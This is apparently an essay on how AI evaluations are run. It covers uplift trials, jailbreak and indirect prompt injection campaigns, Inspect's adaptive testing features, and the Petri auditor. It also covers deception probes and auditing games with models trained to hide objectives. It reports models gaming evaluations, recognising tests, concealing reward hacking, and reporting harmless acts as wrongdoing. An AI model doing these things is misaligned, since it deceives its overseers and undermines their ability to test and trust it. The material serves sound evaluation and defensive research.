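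Under the stricter threshold, detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would take about 600 people per group instead of 350. The guidelines justify the threshold by the harm that false positives could do in a young field. But in a trial about dangerous skills, a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a false negative could lead a company to release a model that helps people build weapons. It is far from obvious that the false positive is worse, so the threshold seems better suited to claims about productivity than to tests for misuse.

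Detailed observation can't replace a comparison of success rates either, because a government deciding whether a model is dangerous needs some idea of how much the model helps. Observing ten participants can show how AI helps or misleads people, but if they are split into two groups of five, a difference of one or two successes will often arise by chance. A reasonable compromise would be to measure progress through many small steps, as the eight-week trial did, and to register that measure as the main outcome beforehand. Each participant would then provide more information than a single pass or fail.

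Reporting standards are less developed for trials than for benchmarks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but the first version covers only benchmarks, partly because companies' reports often include them. In an appendix, they give provisional advice on uplift studies, asking researchers to describe how they found participants, how much AI training people had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what the study was too small to show.

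### What people who run trials ask for

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. By the calculation above, a study of typical size would have missed a doubling from a 6% base rate more than half the time, though many of these studies measured more common outcomes.

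The interviewees' suggestions fall into nine classes, two of which mainly involve shared technical resources. One of these is a library of standard tasks, similar to the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Software can distribute such a library, but somebody still has to design the tasks and try them out on people.

Human uplift trials also need access to fixed versions of models. One interviewee reported that a model began refusing many more requests while the team was designing its experiment. An evaluation framework can record which version answered, but only the company that runs the model can keep an old version available.

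Software could help with three more classes: blocking and monitoring AI use in the control group, having AI agents try out a task before people do, and analysing conversation logs after the trial. A better framework would do little for the remaining four, which are conventions for choosing control groups, ways to deal with differences in AI skill, studies that use gradual product launches, and rules for handling sensitive information.

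Paskov and colleagues also complain that the field lacks common experimental platforms, so teams keep reinventing methods. This is some evidence that software is part of the problem. However, the interviews and the biology trial aren't entirely independent sources, because Hong worked on both. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and companies may have internal tools that outsiders don't know about.

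### Trials that run online

Software matters much more when participants can do everything in a browser. In a trial of political persuasion, for example, a participant can state an opinion, talk to a model and then give their opinion again. Hong and colleagues mention persuasion as an area where randomised trials have already produced surprises. One program can assign people to groups, supply the model, save the conversation and measure the outcome. Most of these steps needed separate tools or staff in the laboratory.

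Several groups have built platforms for such experiments. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system in which people and AI agents can talk, vote and answer surveys together. Over 12 months, 88 researchers used the system to create 597 experiments with 9,195 participants in total. It connects to Prolific, which recruits and pays study participants, and researchers can replace anyone who drops out during a group session. Qian and colleagues built it because most earlier platforms handled one participant at a time or required a lot of programming.

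*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that puts a whole experiment in a single configuration file, including the random assignment, the AI agents' instructions and the surveys. Their studies include one in which 2,234 people were paired with another person or an AI to make advertisements, and another in which 2,500 people negotiated with AI assistance. Ju and Aral write that researchers previously had to build the live infrastructure from scratch, and that this remains slow even with AI writing code. They co-founded the company that develops the platform, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem it solves, but they acknowledge that wider use depends on ethics review, recruitment, access to models and hosting.

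Other tools cover smaller parts of the work. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) introduces Simple Chat, which adds an AI conversation to existing survey platforms such as Qualtrics. *HARP* (2026) describes a platform that records how long people take to write a prompt, what they delete and where they pause. These records could help explain why some participants get so little out of a capable model.

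These platforms mostly serve research on teamwork, group decisions and interface design. A trial about dangerous skills would have extra requirements. The biology trial, for instance, used models with safety classifiers switched off, which a team can't simply request on a public website. The conversations might also contain information that nobody should publish.

Even biology trials can be done on a computer if they leave out the physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. An evaluation framework suits this design well because it can supply the problems, grade the answers and run the models alone for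 comparison.

These results differ sharply from the laboratory trial's, but the studies also differed in their tasks, models and measures of success, so we can't attribute the whole gap to physical work. If software makes computer-based trials much cheaper, though, teams may run more of them and fewer in laboratories, and may then overestimate how much AI helps with real experiments. This would extend the steering view's concern from the choice between trials and benchmarks to the choice between two kinds of trial. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted already strongly doubted that tasks without any physical work are good stand-ins for a realistic threat.

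### How much of the difficulty is software

Better software would save very little of the work in a laboratory trial. According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people working full-time for over a year, or at least 48 person-months. If better software had saved three of those months, which seems generous given that most of the tools already existed, about 94% of the work would have remained. Future trials should be quicker because the team learned a lot from this one, but much of what it learned was about running a laboratory full of beginners.

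METR compares the trial's cost with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks, though it considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. These estimates are a problem for the steering view, which rests on the assumption that frameworks make standard tests far cheaper than trials. A framework saves a benchmark's author a lot of programming, but experts still have to spend time on good questions.

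The case for the steering view is stronger when a new model comes out. Anyone can rerun a benchmark for little more than the cost of the model calls, while a new trial needs new participants. METR replies that benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models beat the experts, which narrows the gap in yearly cost between benchmarks and trials. That is a fair point about benchmarks that compare models with experts, but even an easy test can show that a new model is worse than the last one.

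Better software could still help with the tedious job of finding the places where a model gave wrong advice. METR asks how a team can do this when there are hundreds of pages of conversations to go through. A framework that already uses models to grade answers could flag likely mistakes for an expert to check. The team would first have to convert the conversations into the framework's format, which is an ordinary programming task.

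Software can be a large share of the work in online trials, but most of the features Inspect lacks for them belong in a platform for experiments on people. Such a platform has to track consent, payment, dropouts and groups, and there is no strong reason for Inspect to duplicate that. Connecting the two makes the most sense for a trial on computer security, where the platform could manage the participants while Inspect ran the practice machines and graded the results.

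The speed of model releases would remain a problem even with excellent software. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks companies run on every new model still predict real uplift well. This approach makes sense, but it relies on companies being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release. If a company has published the model's weights, a trial that finds serious uplift six months later comes too late.

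## Long red-teaming campaigns and tests that adapt as they run

Much of the cost of a red-teaming campaign is people's time, as in a laboratory trial. But red-teamers are trying to make the model fail, and they change their approach after every attempt. They learn a little about the model's safeguards from each refusal, so a tester is more skilled after a week than on the first day. A campaign therefore can't use a fixed list of test items. The attempts also depend on one another, so the usual standard error of a pass rate doesn't apply.

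A red-teaming campaign also has to measure something different from a benchmark. If a persistent enough person can eventually get past a safeguard, the useful measure is how much time and effort that takes.

### Effort until failure

Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours to find a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Two succeed, after 25 and 35 hours, and the other eight use their full 40 hours. The campaign takes 25 + 35 + (8 × 40) = 380 hours, or 190 hours of work per success. The success rate is 20%, but that figure leaves out the effort and depends heavily on the time limit. With a 20-hour limit, it would have been 0%.

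The figure of 190 hours is very uncertain because it rests on two successes. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% interval runs from about 53 to 1,570 hours. That assumption is doubtful for people who learn as they go. Nobody succeeded in their first 24 hours, which account for 240 of the 380 hours. Both successes came in the remaining 140 hours, a rate of one per 70 hours. This could still be luck, since even if every hour were equally productive, both successes would fall in those 140 hours about one time in seven.

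Hours per success can also hide how quickly some attackers succeed. If two of ten testers broke a second model after only one and two hours, while the other eight again used all 40, the total would be 323 hours, or about 162 per success. That is fairly close to the first model's 190, even though a lucky or talented attacker could break the second model in an hour or two.

Reporting a whole curve is therefore better. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats the first jailbreak as an event in time, much as medical researchers treat a relapse. Its discovery curve gives the probability that a tester has found a jailbreak by each level of effort. In the invented example, the first model's curve stays at zero until hour 25, then rises to 10%, and reaches 20% at hour 35. The second model's curve is at 20% by hour two. *Helpful to a Fault* measures effort in strategies tried instead of hours, and condenses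 each curve into a single number that is larger when jailbreaks come earlier.

A tester who gives up after 40 hours has only shown that 40 hours weren't enough. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Inspect usually marks such an attempt incorrect, so the score doesn't show that the tester might have succeeded with more time. The log keeps the times and token counts, so an analyst can reconstruct the curve of success against effort afterwards.

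### Counting hours, attempts and dollars

Effort is hard to measure when people do the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which outsiders tried to get past filters that block dangerous conversations. The researchers had no timesheets, so they divided time into fixed intervals and counted a tester as active in any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, though those reports may be too high. An Inspect log would have the same gap, because it can record when each query arrived but not whether the tester was working between queries.

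A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), asked testers to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. It also counted queries, but only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people may have joined to use the model for other things. This cutoff seems sensible, though it could exclude a skilled tester who rarely triggers a refusal.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how many attempts testers needed to attack OpenAI's o1-preview successfully at five settings for how much computation it used before answering. The testers didn't know which setting they faced, and they continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The researchers then compared the average number of attempts per success across settings. A standard test instead fixes the number of attempts and counts successes. If the attempts are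 independent and success is rare, 20 successes give an average with a relative standard error of about 1/√20, or 22%. Against a very robust model, though, a campaign that requires 20 successes might never finish.

Money is a third option. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the amount spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, meaning jailbreaks that work across a whole set of dangerous requests. The paper points out that this average can understate the cost of finding the first jailbreak. If $10,000 buys 100 jailbreaks, the average is $100 each, but most of the money may have gone on finding the first one when the rest are minor variants of it. Because an attacker needs only one, the paper also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

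### A public competition

Competitions are one way to get many hours of human effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies sponsored. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Participants tried to make 13 models misbehave in specified ways, using a website that gave feedback in real time. The competition ran in two waves over two weeks, after a trial round that the researchers left out of the results.

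People who choose their own targets may all attack the model they expect to be weakest. To limit this, the organisers gave the models different random false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. The site selected the first model by default, so the default was effectively random too.

Participants could try an attack several times in a chat before submitting it. The final data contain 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people. The success rate is 12.8% per submission but only 3.2% per chat. The per-chat rate is closer to a measure of effort.

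In an earlier competition, the success rate varied widely with the choice of denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people, or roughly 3.4% per attempt. The overall success rate per user session was 12.7%. On a selected subset of the data, success rates approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

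Inspect would be an odd choice for hosting such an event, which needs accounts, a public website and instant feedback. It is more useful afterwards, when a team can run the successful attacks as a fixed list against any new model. The attacks from the earlier competition also worked on models that weren't included in it. But a replay is a weaker test than a live campaign, because nobody adjusts the attacks when they fail. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand new ones.

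### Samples that depend on earlier results

Inspect supports tests without a fixed list through a feature named `SampleSource`, which an author supplies in place of the dataset. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it works in three steps:

1. `initial_samples()` provides the seed, which is the set of samples that run first.
2. `sample_complete()` runs each time a sample finishes. It receives the result and can return follow-up samples, which start as soon as there is capacity.
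3. When no samples are left in progress, Inspect calls `next_samples()`, which can supply more, wait for outside input, or return `None` to end the task.

This would suit an automated red-teaming campaign. Each attack would be a sample with its own sandbox, limits and score, and the code in step 2 would write the next attack based on the last result. Human testers could also take part, because step 3 can wait for typed input, but the team would have to build the page they type into.

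AISI's own example is a test that gets harder until the model fails. It starts with one seed sample at difficulty 1. Whenever the model passes, the source adds a sample one level higher, up to level 10. A model that first fails at level *k* + 1 has passed *k* samples out of *k* + 1, so its accuracy is *k*/(*k* + 1). The table compares this test with a fixed one that always runs all ten levels, assuming the model would fail every level above its first failure.

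| Highest level passed | Samples in the adaptive test | Accuracy in the adaptive test | Accuracy in the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The model that reaches level 9 has only slightly higher accuracy than the one that reaches level 4. The level reached is the real result, so the test's author has to write a few lines of code to report it. The usual average would look normal but mislead readers.

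The level reached also has a weakness, because a single unlucky failure ends the test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each level, regardless of difficulty, would reach only about level 6 on average and would complete all ten levels 35% of the time. A better design might stop only after two or three failures at the same level.

Turning on epochs to reduce this kind of luck can multiply the number of runs. `sample_complete()` runs after every epoch, and each follow-up sample also runs for all epochs. With two epochs, a model that passes level 1 twice triggers two samples at level 2, each of which runs twice. If the model never fails, there are four runs at level 2, eight at level 3 and 1,024 at level 10, for a total of 2,046 instead of 20. With three epochs, the total would be 88,572 instead of 30. AISI warns about this and suggests having the source respond only once per sample. An author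 can also cap the total number of samples.

Some of Inspect's other features assume that the list of samples is known, so they change or stop working:

- Early stopping, which skips samples or epochs that earlier results have made unnecessary, isn't available.
- A user can't select samples by position, such as the tenth to the twentieth, because generated samples have no position in a dataset.
- If the author sets an error threshold as a share of samples, such as 10%, Inspect checks it only at the end. The total grows during the run, so a few early errors could otherwise exceed the threshold. A badly broken run can therefore continue to the end, unless the author sets the threshold as a number of errors.
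- The log's dataset field describes only the seed. In the difficulty example, it would list one sample even if ten had run, and tools that rely on it will undercount. The results section has the correct total.

None of these losses is severe, but the last could easily confuse an outside reviewer who wants to know how much testing took place.

The loss of early stopping matters less than it might seem, because that feature serves a different kind of adaptive test from a red-teaming campaign. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a component that receives the full list of samples at the start and decides before each run whether to skip it. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that similarly keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that, in an evaluation with 200 items and ten epochs, the method removed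 between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. This can save a lot of money, but the method only chooses among questions somebody has already written, while a red-teaming campaign has to come up with new ones.

`SampleSource` is also very new. AISI's *Changelog* dates it to version 0.3.250, on 28 July 2026. Until a fix on 25 September, generated samples that used Docker, the most common kind of container, could fail to start. Until 28 October, one of the standard functions for reading logs missed samples that a source had added during the run. *Safactory*'s complaint that systems like Inspect take fixed tasks as their basic unit was therefore fair for most of Inspect's history, but it is now out of date. A team that tried the feature in August may still have found it unreliable.

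### Keeping a long run going

Three other features that matter for long campaigns also arrived in 2026.

| Feature | Arrived in 2026 | What it permits | What a custom agent must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 23 May | An operator can interrupt an agent and send it messages | `agent_channel()` around its main loop |
| Control channel | 15 June, at first only for observing | An operator can inspect, pause, cancel or adjust a run from another terminal | Nothing |
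| Checkpointing | 22 June | A sample can resume after a crash | `checkpointer()` around its main loop, `tick()` on every turn, and `track()` for each variable to save |

A crash is the most obvious problem for an attempt that lasts for days, and checkpointing lets the agent continue after one. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect saves the agent's conversation, the files in its sandbox's home directory, and the sample's history, by default about every 500,000 tokens. After a crash, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, puts the files back and resumes the agent. It doesn't restore running programs or open network connections, so a hacking agent could still have its notes but lose its connection to the target machine. For security reasons, Inspect also rejects certain special files when restoring a sample, including programs that run with another user's privileges. A hacking agent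 might well create one in a saved folder, which would make its sample impossible to resume.

A bug could also distort measurements of effort. Until 30 August, a resumed sample started again with its full budget of tokens, time and money, so an attempt that crashed and was resumed could receive far more than its intended limit.

The control channel lets an operator look at a running sample, score its work so far, pause a task, rerun a failed sample or let current samples finish without starting new ones. Commands for cancelling work followed on 17 July, and the ability to change the time, token and message limits of running samples followed on 21 August. AISI's *Control Channel* also describes a safeguard for teams that use an AI agent to watch their runs. By default, the commands that report on individual samples leave out anything the tested model wrote, because that text could contain instructions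 aimed at that agent.

Changing limits during a run is convenient but can distort the result. If an operator gives extra time only to attempts that look close to success, the success rate no longer corresponds to any fixed budget. Inspect's log records each change of settings, who made it and when, and the limits each sample ran under. A careful reader can therefore detect the problem from the log, but not from the headline success rate alone.

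Intervention is useful when a human expert wants to steer an automated attacker. AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains that the log marks every message from an operator, so readers can tell the person's contribution from the agent's. Inspect's built-in agents already support intervention. Custom agents need extra code before an operator can send them messages, though the operator can watch them and cancel their work without it. In both cases, the additions take roughly a dozen lines around the agent's main loop, but an agent with complicated internal state will need more to be safe to resume.

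### Limits that end a test too early

A time or token limit can make a model look weaker than it is, just as the 20-hour limit made the invented testers look harmless. AISI has found this in its own evaluations. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

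In AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks, around 8% of tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the length of task, in skilled human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the past year was around 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a low cap understated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

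The reason seems to be that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI had tested this relationship only in hacking and software engineering. More tokens made no difference on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) concludes that a plain score is fine when extra tokens barely change it, but otherwise the measure has to account for token use.

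Inspect's design didn't cause this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and used Inspect's own method for summarising earlier parts of a conversation that grew too long. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and a separate model ended the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. Repeated submission makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether something worked, but it would reward guessing on a question with only a few possible answers.

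AISI chose the old token limit itself, and raising it only requires changing one setting and paying for more tokens. This supports the explanation based on resources more than the one based on frameworks steering developers' choices. Still, someone who copies the limit from an existing test may never check whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

### Petri, an auditor that adapts

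The best-known adaptive safety test that runs inside Inspect is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. It looks for worrying behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then invents the details and plays everyone that the target, the model under test, meets. A judge model grades the finished conversation.

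Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one audit in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode. The auditor writes a system message and an opening message, and the target replies. Based on the reply, the auditor may send another message or make up the result of a tool the target tried to use, since no real tool runs. The loop continues until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

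The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If the target responds to a reckless plan by urging the user to talk to somebody first, the auditor can go back and present a milder version of the plan. The auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch, which the target can no longer see. It can therefore learn from earlier attempts within a few minutes, and this kind of learning is what distinguishes red-teaming from a benchmark. The judge reads all the branches and scores the target from 1 to 10 on each kind of behaviour. It also grades the audit, including whether the scenario was realistic and whether the auditor got stuck in a loop.

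Rollbacks make the scores harder to interpret. A target that misbehaves immediately and one that misbehaves on the sixth branch might get similar scores, although the second was harder to break. The log contains the branches, so a researcher could count them and draw a discovery curve, but the standard scores don't include one.

In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about being tested complicates the comparison. More surprisingly, models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in candy. Reading the transcripts revealed this behaviour better than the average scores did, and Anthropic recommends using both.

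Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and tried to make the scenarios more realistic. A classifier now checked the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten. Together with better seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models appeared to recognise the test by a median of 47%. But it also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that the target models missed them, so a lower score on those scenarios may mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

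Petri 3.0 split the auditor and the target into separate components, so users can change either one without the other. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. AISI has used Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists more than 170 seed instructions and 38 kinds of behaviour to score, and users start an audit with the ordinary `inspect eval` command. *A multi agent extension for Petri* adapts it for several targets.

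Petri shows that an adaptive audit can be built in Inspect. As Anthropic's *Core Concepts* explains, Petri supplies its own solver and scorer for an ordinary Inspect task and keeps Inspect's logs, parallel runs and connections to model providers. But its developers had to write a good deal themselves. Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target* documents a channel that carries the auditor's commands to the target and the replies back, and a caching rule that prevents two branches with identical text from receiving the same stored reply. Petri's current maintainers also help develop Inspect, so their success doesn't show how hard the work would be for an outside team.

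Petri also adapts only within each sample. The seed instructions form a fixed list, and every audit ends with a score. Each audit is independent, so an auditor that discovers a weakness under one seed instruction doesn't use that discovery under the next. Petri therefore keeps most of the standard pattern and puts all the flexibility in the solver, where it was easiest to add. This is good evidence that standard frameworks are flexible enough for a 30-turn audit, but much weaker evidence that they can support a campaign in which testers build on each other's discoveries for weeks.

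Most of the work in a human red-teaming campaign would still be the testers' time, whatever software they used. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis with Petri in minutes of hands-on work, while the invented campaign took 380 hours. A team could therefore easily run hundreds of automated audits and never run the human campaign, as the steering view predicts. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how often people find failures that automated auditors miss. A team could check by giving human testers and automated auditors the same model and targets, then comparing their discovery curves.

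## Audits that read a model's internals

Human red-teamers and automated auditors such as Petri judge a model by what it writes. That may not be enough if the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. A white-box audit also examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A team can now run such an audit inside Inspect on an open model, whose weights anyone can download. To audit a closed model this way, the team first needs the company's permission, which is hard to get. It is uncertain how often activations reveal a problem that good questioning would miss.

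### Probes, steering and activation oracles

A language model divides text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Most of the methods below read or change the residual stream at one layer.

A probe is a small classifier that recognises some property, such as dishonesty, from activations. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the numbers for one token, the simplest kind of probe computes

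*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples they have labelled honest or dishonest. A high *s* suggests dishonesty in new text, as long as the new text is similar enough to the examples.

Steering changes the activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as ones that lead to honest and dishonest replies, and calculate the difference between the two sets of activations. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model is writing, which pushes it towards one side of the contrast. An auditor might steer a model towards honesty and then ask whether it has been hiding anything.

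An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. The auditor copies a list of numbers from the model under test into the oracle's own activations and asks what the numbers represent. The answer is easy to read, but it can be wrong, like any other model output.

An interface that only takes and returns text can't support probes or steering. A probe needs a request that names a layer and a response that contains thousands of numbers per token. Steering needs a request that contains such numbers. lm-evaluation-harness can also request log-probabilities, but these only measure how likely the model is to produce a given text.

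### Why fast servers make activations hard to collect

On a small model, a researcher can attach a few lines of code to a layer and save whatever passes through it. Large models usually run on inference servers, programs that keep expensive chips as busy as possible, and the techniques that make these servers fast get in the way. The interpretability company Goodfire ran into this with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes four complications:

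- The server merges tokens from many requests into one batch, and the mix changes as new requests arrive. Somebody has to work out afterwards which numbers belong to which request.
- It cuts long prompts into chunks, so the activations for a single document can arrive in several pieces.
- The model is too large for one chip, so Goodfire spread it over eight. Code that saves activations on every chip gets eight incomplete sets, or eight identical copies if it saves them just after the chips have combined their results.
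- Servers often record a sequence of chip operations in advance and replay it. It is difficult to add code to the recording that saves activations for some requests and not for others.

Goodfire modified an open-source server, SGLang, to save activations right after the chips combined their results. It did not use the recorded sequences, because they mainly speed up writing and Goodfire only needed the model to read. A model can read all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to write new ones one by one. The modified server processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight chips, so ten such machines could process three billion tokens in six hours. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year.

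vLLM, another popular server, has the same gap. According to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, it doesn't let users read or change a model's internal states. Their plug-in, developed at IBM, adds both abilities and keeps the recorded sequences, so it slows writing only a little. It can also read attention, which is how strongly the model connects each token to the others. One of its examples is a probe that runs before an agent acts and estimates whether the next action follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's result. Ko and colleagues warn that capturing too much can slow the server considerably.

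A team that wrote all its own test scripts would have to solve the same problems before it could run a probe on a model of this size, so none of these difficulties comes from an evaluation framework.

### A deception probe inside Inspect

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in that makes activations from vLLM available in Inspect. Alan Cooney developed it, and AISI publishes it through the same GitHub account as Inspect. As Cooney's *vLLM-lens* explains, installing it adds a model provider to Inspect, so a user only has to put `vllm-lens/` in front of the model's name.

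The developers illustrate it with a scorer of fewer than 20 lines that checks a finished conversation for deception.

1. The scorer sends the whole conversation to the model a second time and asks for just one new token. It ignores that token, because the purpose of the call is to make the model read the conversation again.
2. A field called `extra_body`, where authors can put options that Inspect doesn't define, contains the instruction `output_residual_stream` and the number of a layer.
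3. The server returns the activations with the token, and the scorer finds them under `output.metadata["activations"]`.
4. The probe gives each token a score, and the scorer returns the average.

This code is only a sketch. Python would reject the function's first line as published, because a parameter without a default value follows one with a default. The average covers every token in the conversation, including the user's, whereas researchers normally run a probe on some of the tokens the model wrote.

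Making a second call is a sensible design because the scorer needs only the conversation, so it works with any solver. But the model may not receive the same text the second time. Some chat formats leave out a model's earlier reasoning, and that reasoning may be where a deception probe would detect the most. An author should check whether the reasoning was included before trusting a low score.

The probe reuses most of Inspect: the dataset, the solver, the record of the conversation, the parallel runs, the limits and the log. But the scorer and the server exchange data through `extra_body` and `metadata`, which are both free-form. Inspect has no definition of a layer, a token position or an activation, so it can't check that data. If an author misspells the option or switches to a provider that doesn't support it, the problem will probably first appear as an error when the scorer looks for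 activations that aren't there.

The example also doesn't define an overall result. A probe's average score doesn't measure accuracy, so the author has to choose a threshold above which a conversation counts as deceptive. A low threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest conversations. These additions take little work compared with modifying an inference server, and they seem worth making to get the rest of the framework.

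vLLM-Lens can steer a model as well as read it, and Cooney gives an example with an activation oracle. The developers suggest using such an oracle inside Petri, where it could examine the target's activations while the auditor talks to it. Apollo Research had hoped for tools of this kind when it adopted Inspect.

### Speed tests and limits

Previously, auditors often generated conversations on a fast server, then loaded the model again in a slower library to read its activations. vLLM-Lens does both jobs on one server. In a speed test, its developers had OPT-30B, an older Meta model, complete 1,000 prompts on a single chip while they saved every token's activations at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as a version of the interpretability library nnsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, another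 interpretability library. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations.

In another test, they ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using much larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
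| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

The run on Kimi K2.5 used about 71 minutes of chip time in total, which is very little for a trillion-parameter model. Handling models this large matters because some behaviour may appear only in them. Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM 5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being evaluated, but did not find these behaviours in smaller models.

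The speed comparison deserves some caution. The developers acknowledge that they ran it on the same cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens. They also expect nnsight to catch up. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one chip but was still 1.9 times slower on four.

vLLM-Lens also covers only part of what interpretability researchers do. It reads and changes the residual stream and nothing else, so an auditor who wants attention patterns needs vLLM Hook, another library or some extra code. Somebody who wants to study in detail how a small model works would probably be better off with TransformerLens or nnsight, which are slower but allow many more kinds of experiment.

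### How much space activations take

An Inspect log can hold every word of a long attempt, but storing all the activations too would be impractical. Goodfire needed about 33 terabytes to store compressed activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for three billion tokens, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

At that rate, a transcript of 100,000 tokens needs

100,000 × 11 kB = 1.1 GB

for one layer. The text itself takes up about 400 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token, so the activations are almost 3,000 times as large. If a model has 60 layers and somebody saves all of them, the total is 66 gigabytes for one attempt at one test item. vLLM-Lens also encodes activations as text to send them from the server to Inspect, which adds about a third to their size in transit.

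Applying the probe immediately and keeping only its scores is usually better. With an open model, this loses very little, because anyone with the transcript and the same weights can recompute the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The deception scorer already relies on this. With a closed model, an outside reader can't repeat the calculation and has to trust the probe's score.

### Can an open-ended audit have a score?

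A probe produces a number for each conversation, so it fits easily into a scorer. A full audit starts from a much vaguer question, whether anything is wrong with the model, and nobody knows the answer in advance.

One solution is to give a model a known hidden objective and test whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The 95% Wilson interval for their success rate is 30% to 95%, and all four teams studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such audits would succeed in general.

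Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The technique requires more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives, but no access to the model's activations or other internals.

People can't repeat an auditing game, because they already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, by two training methods, and used two further methods to teach the models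 not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

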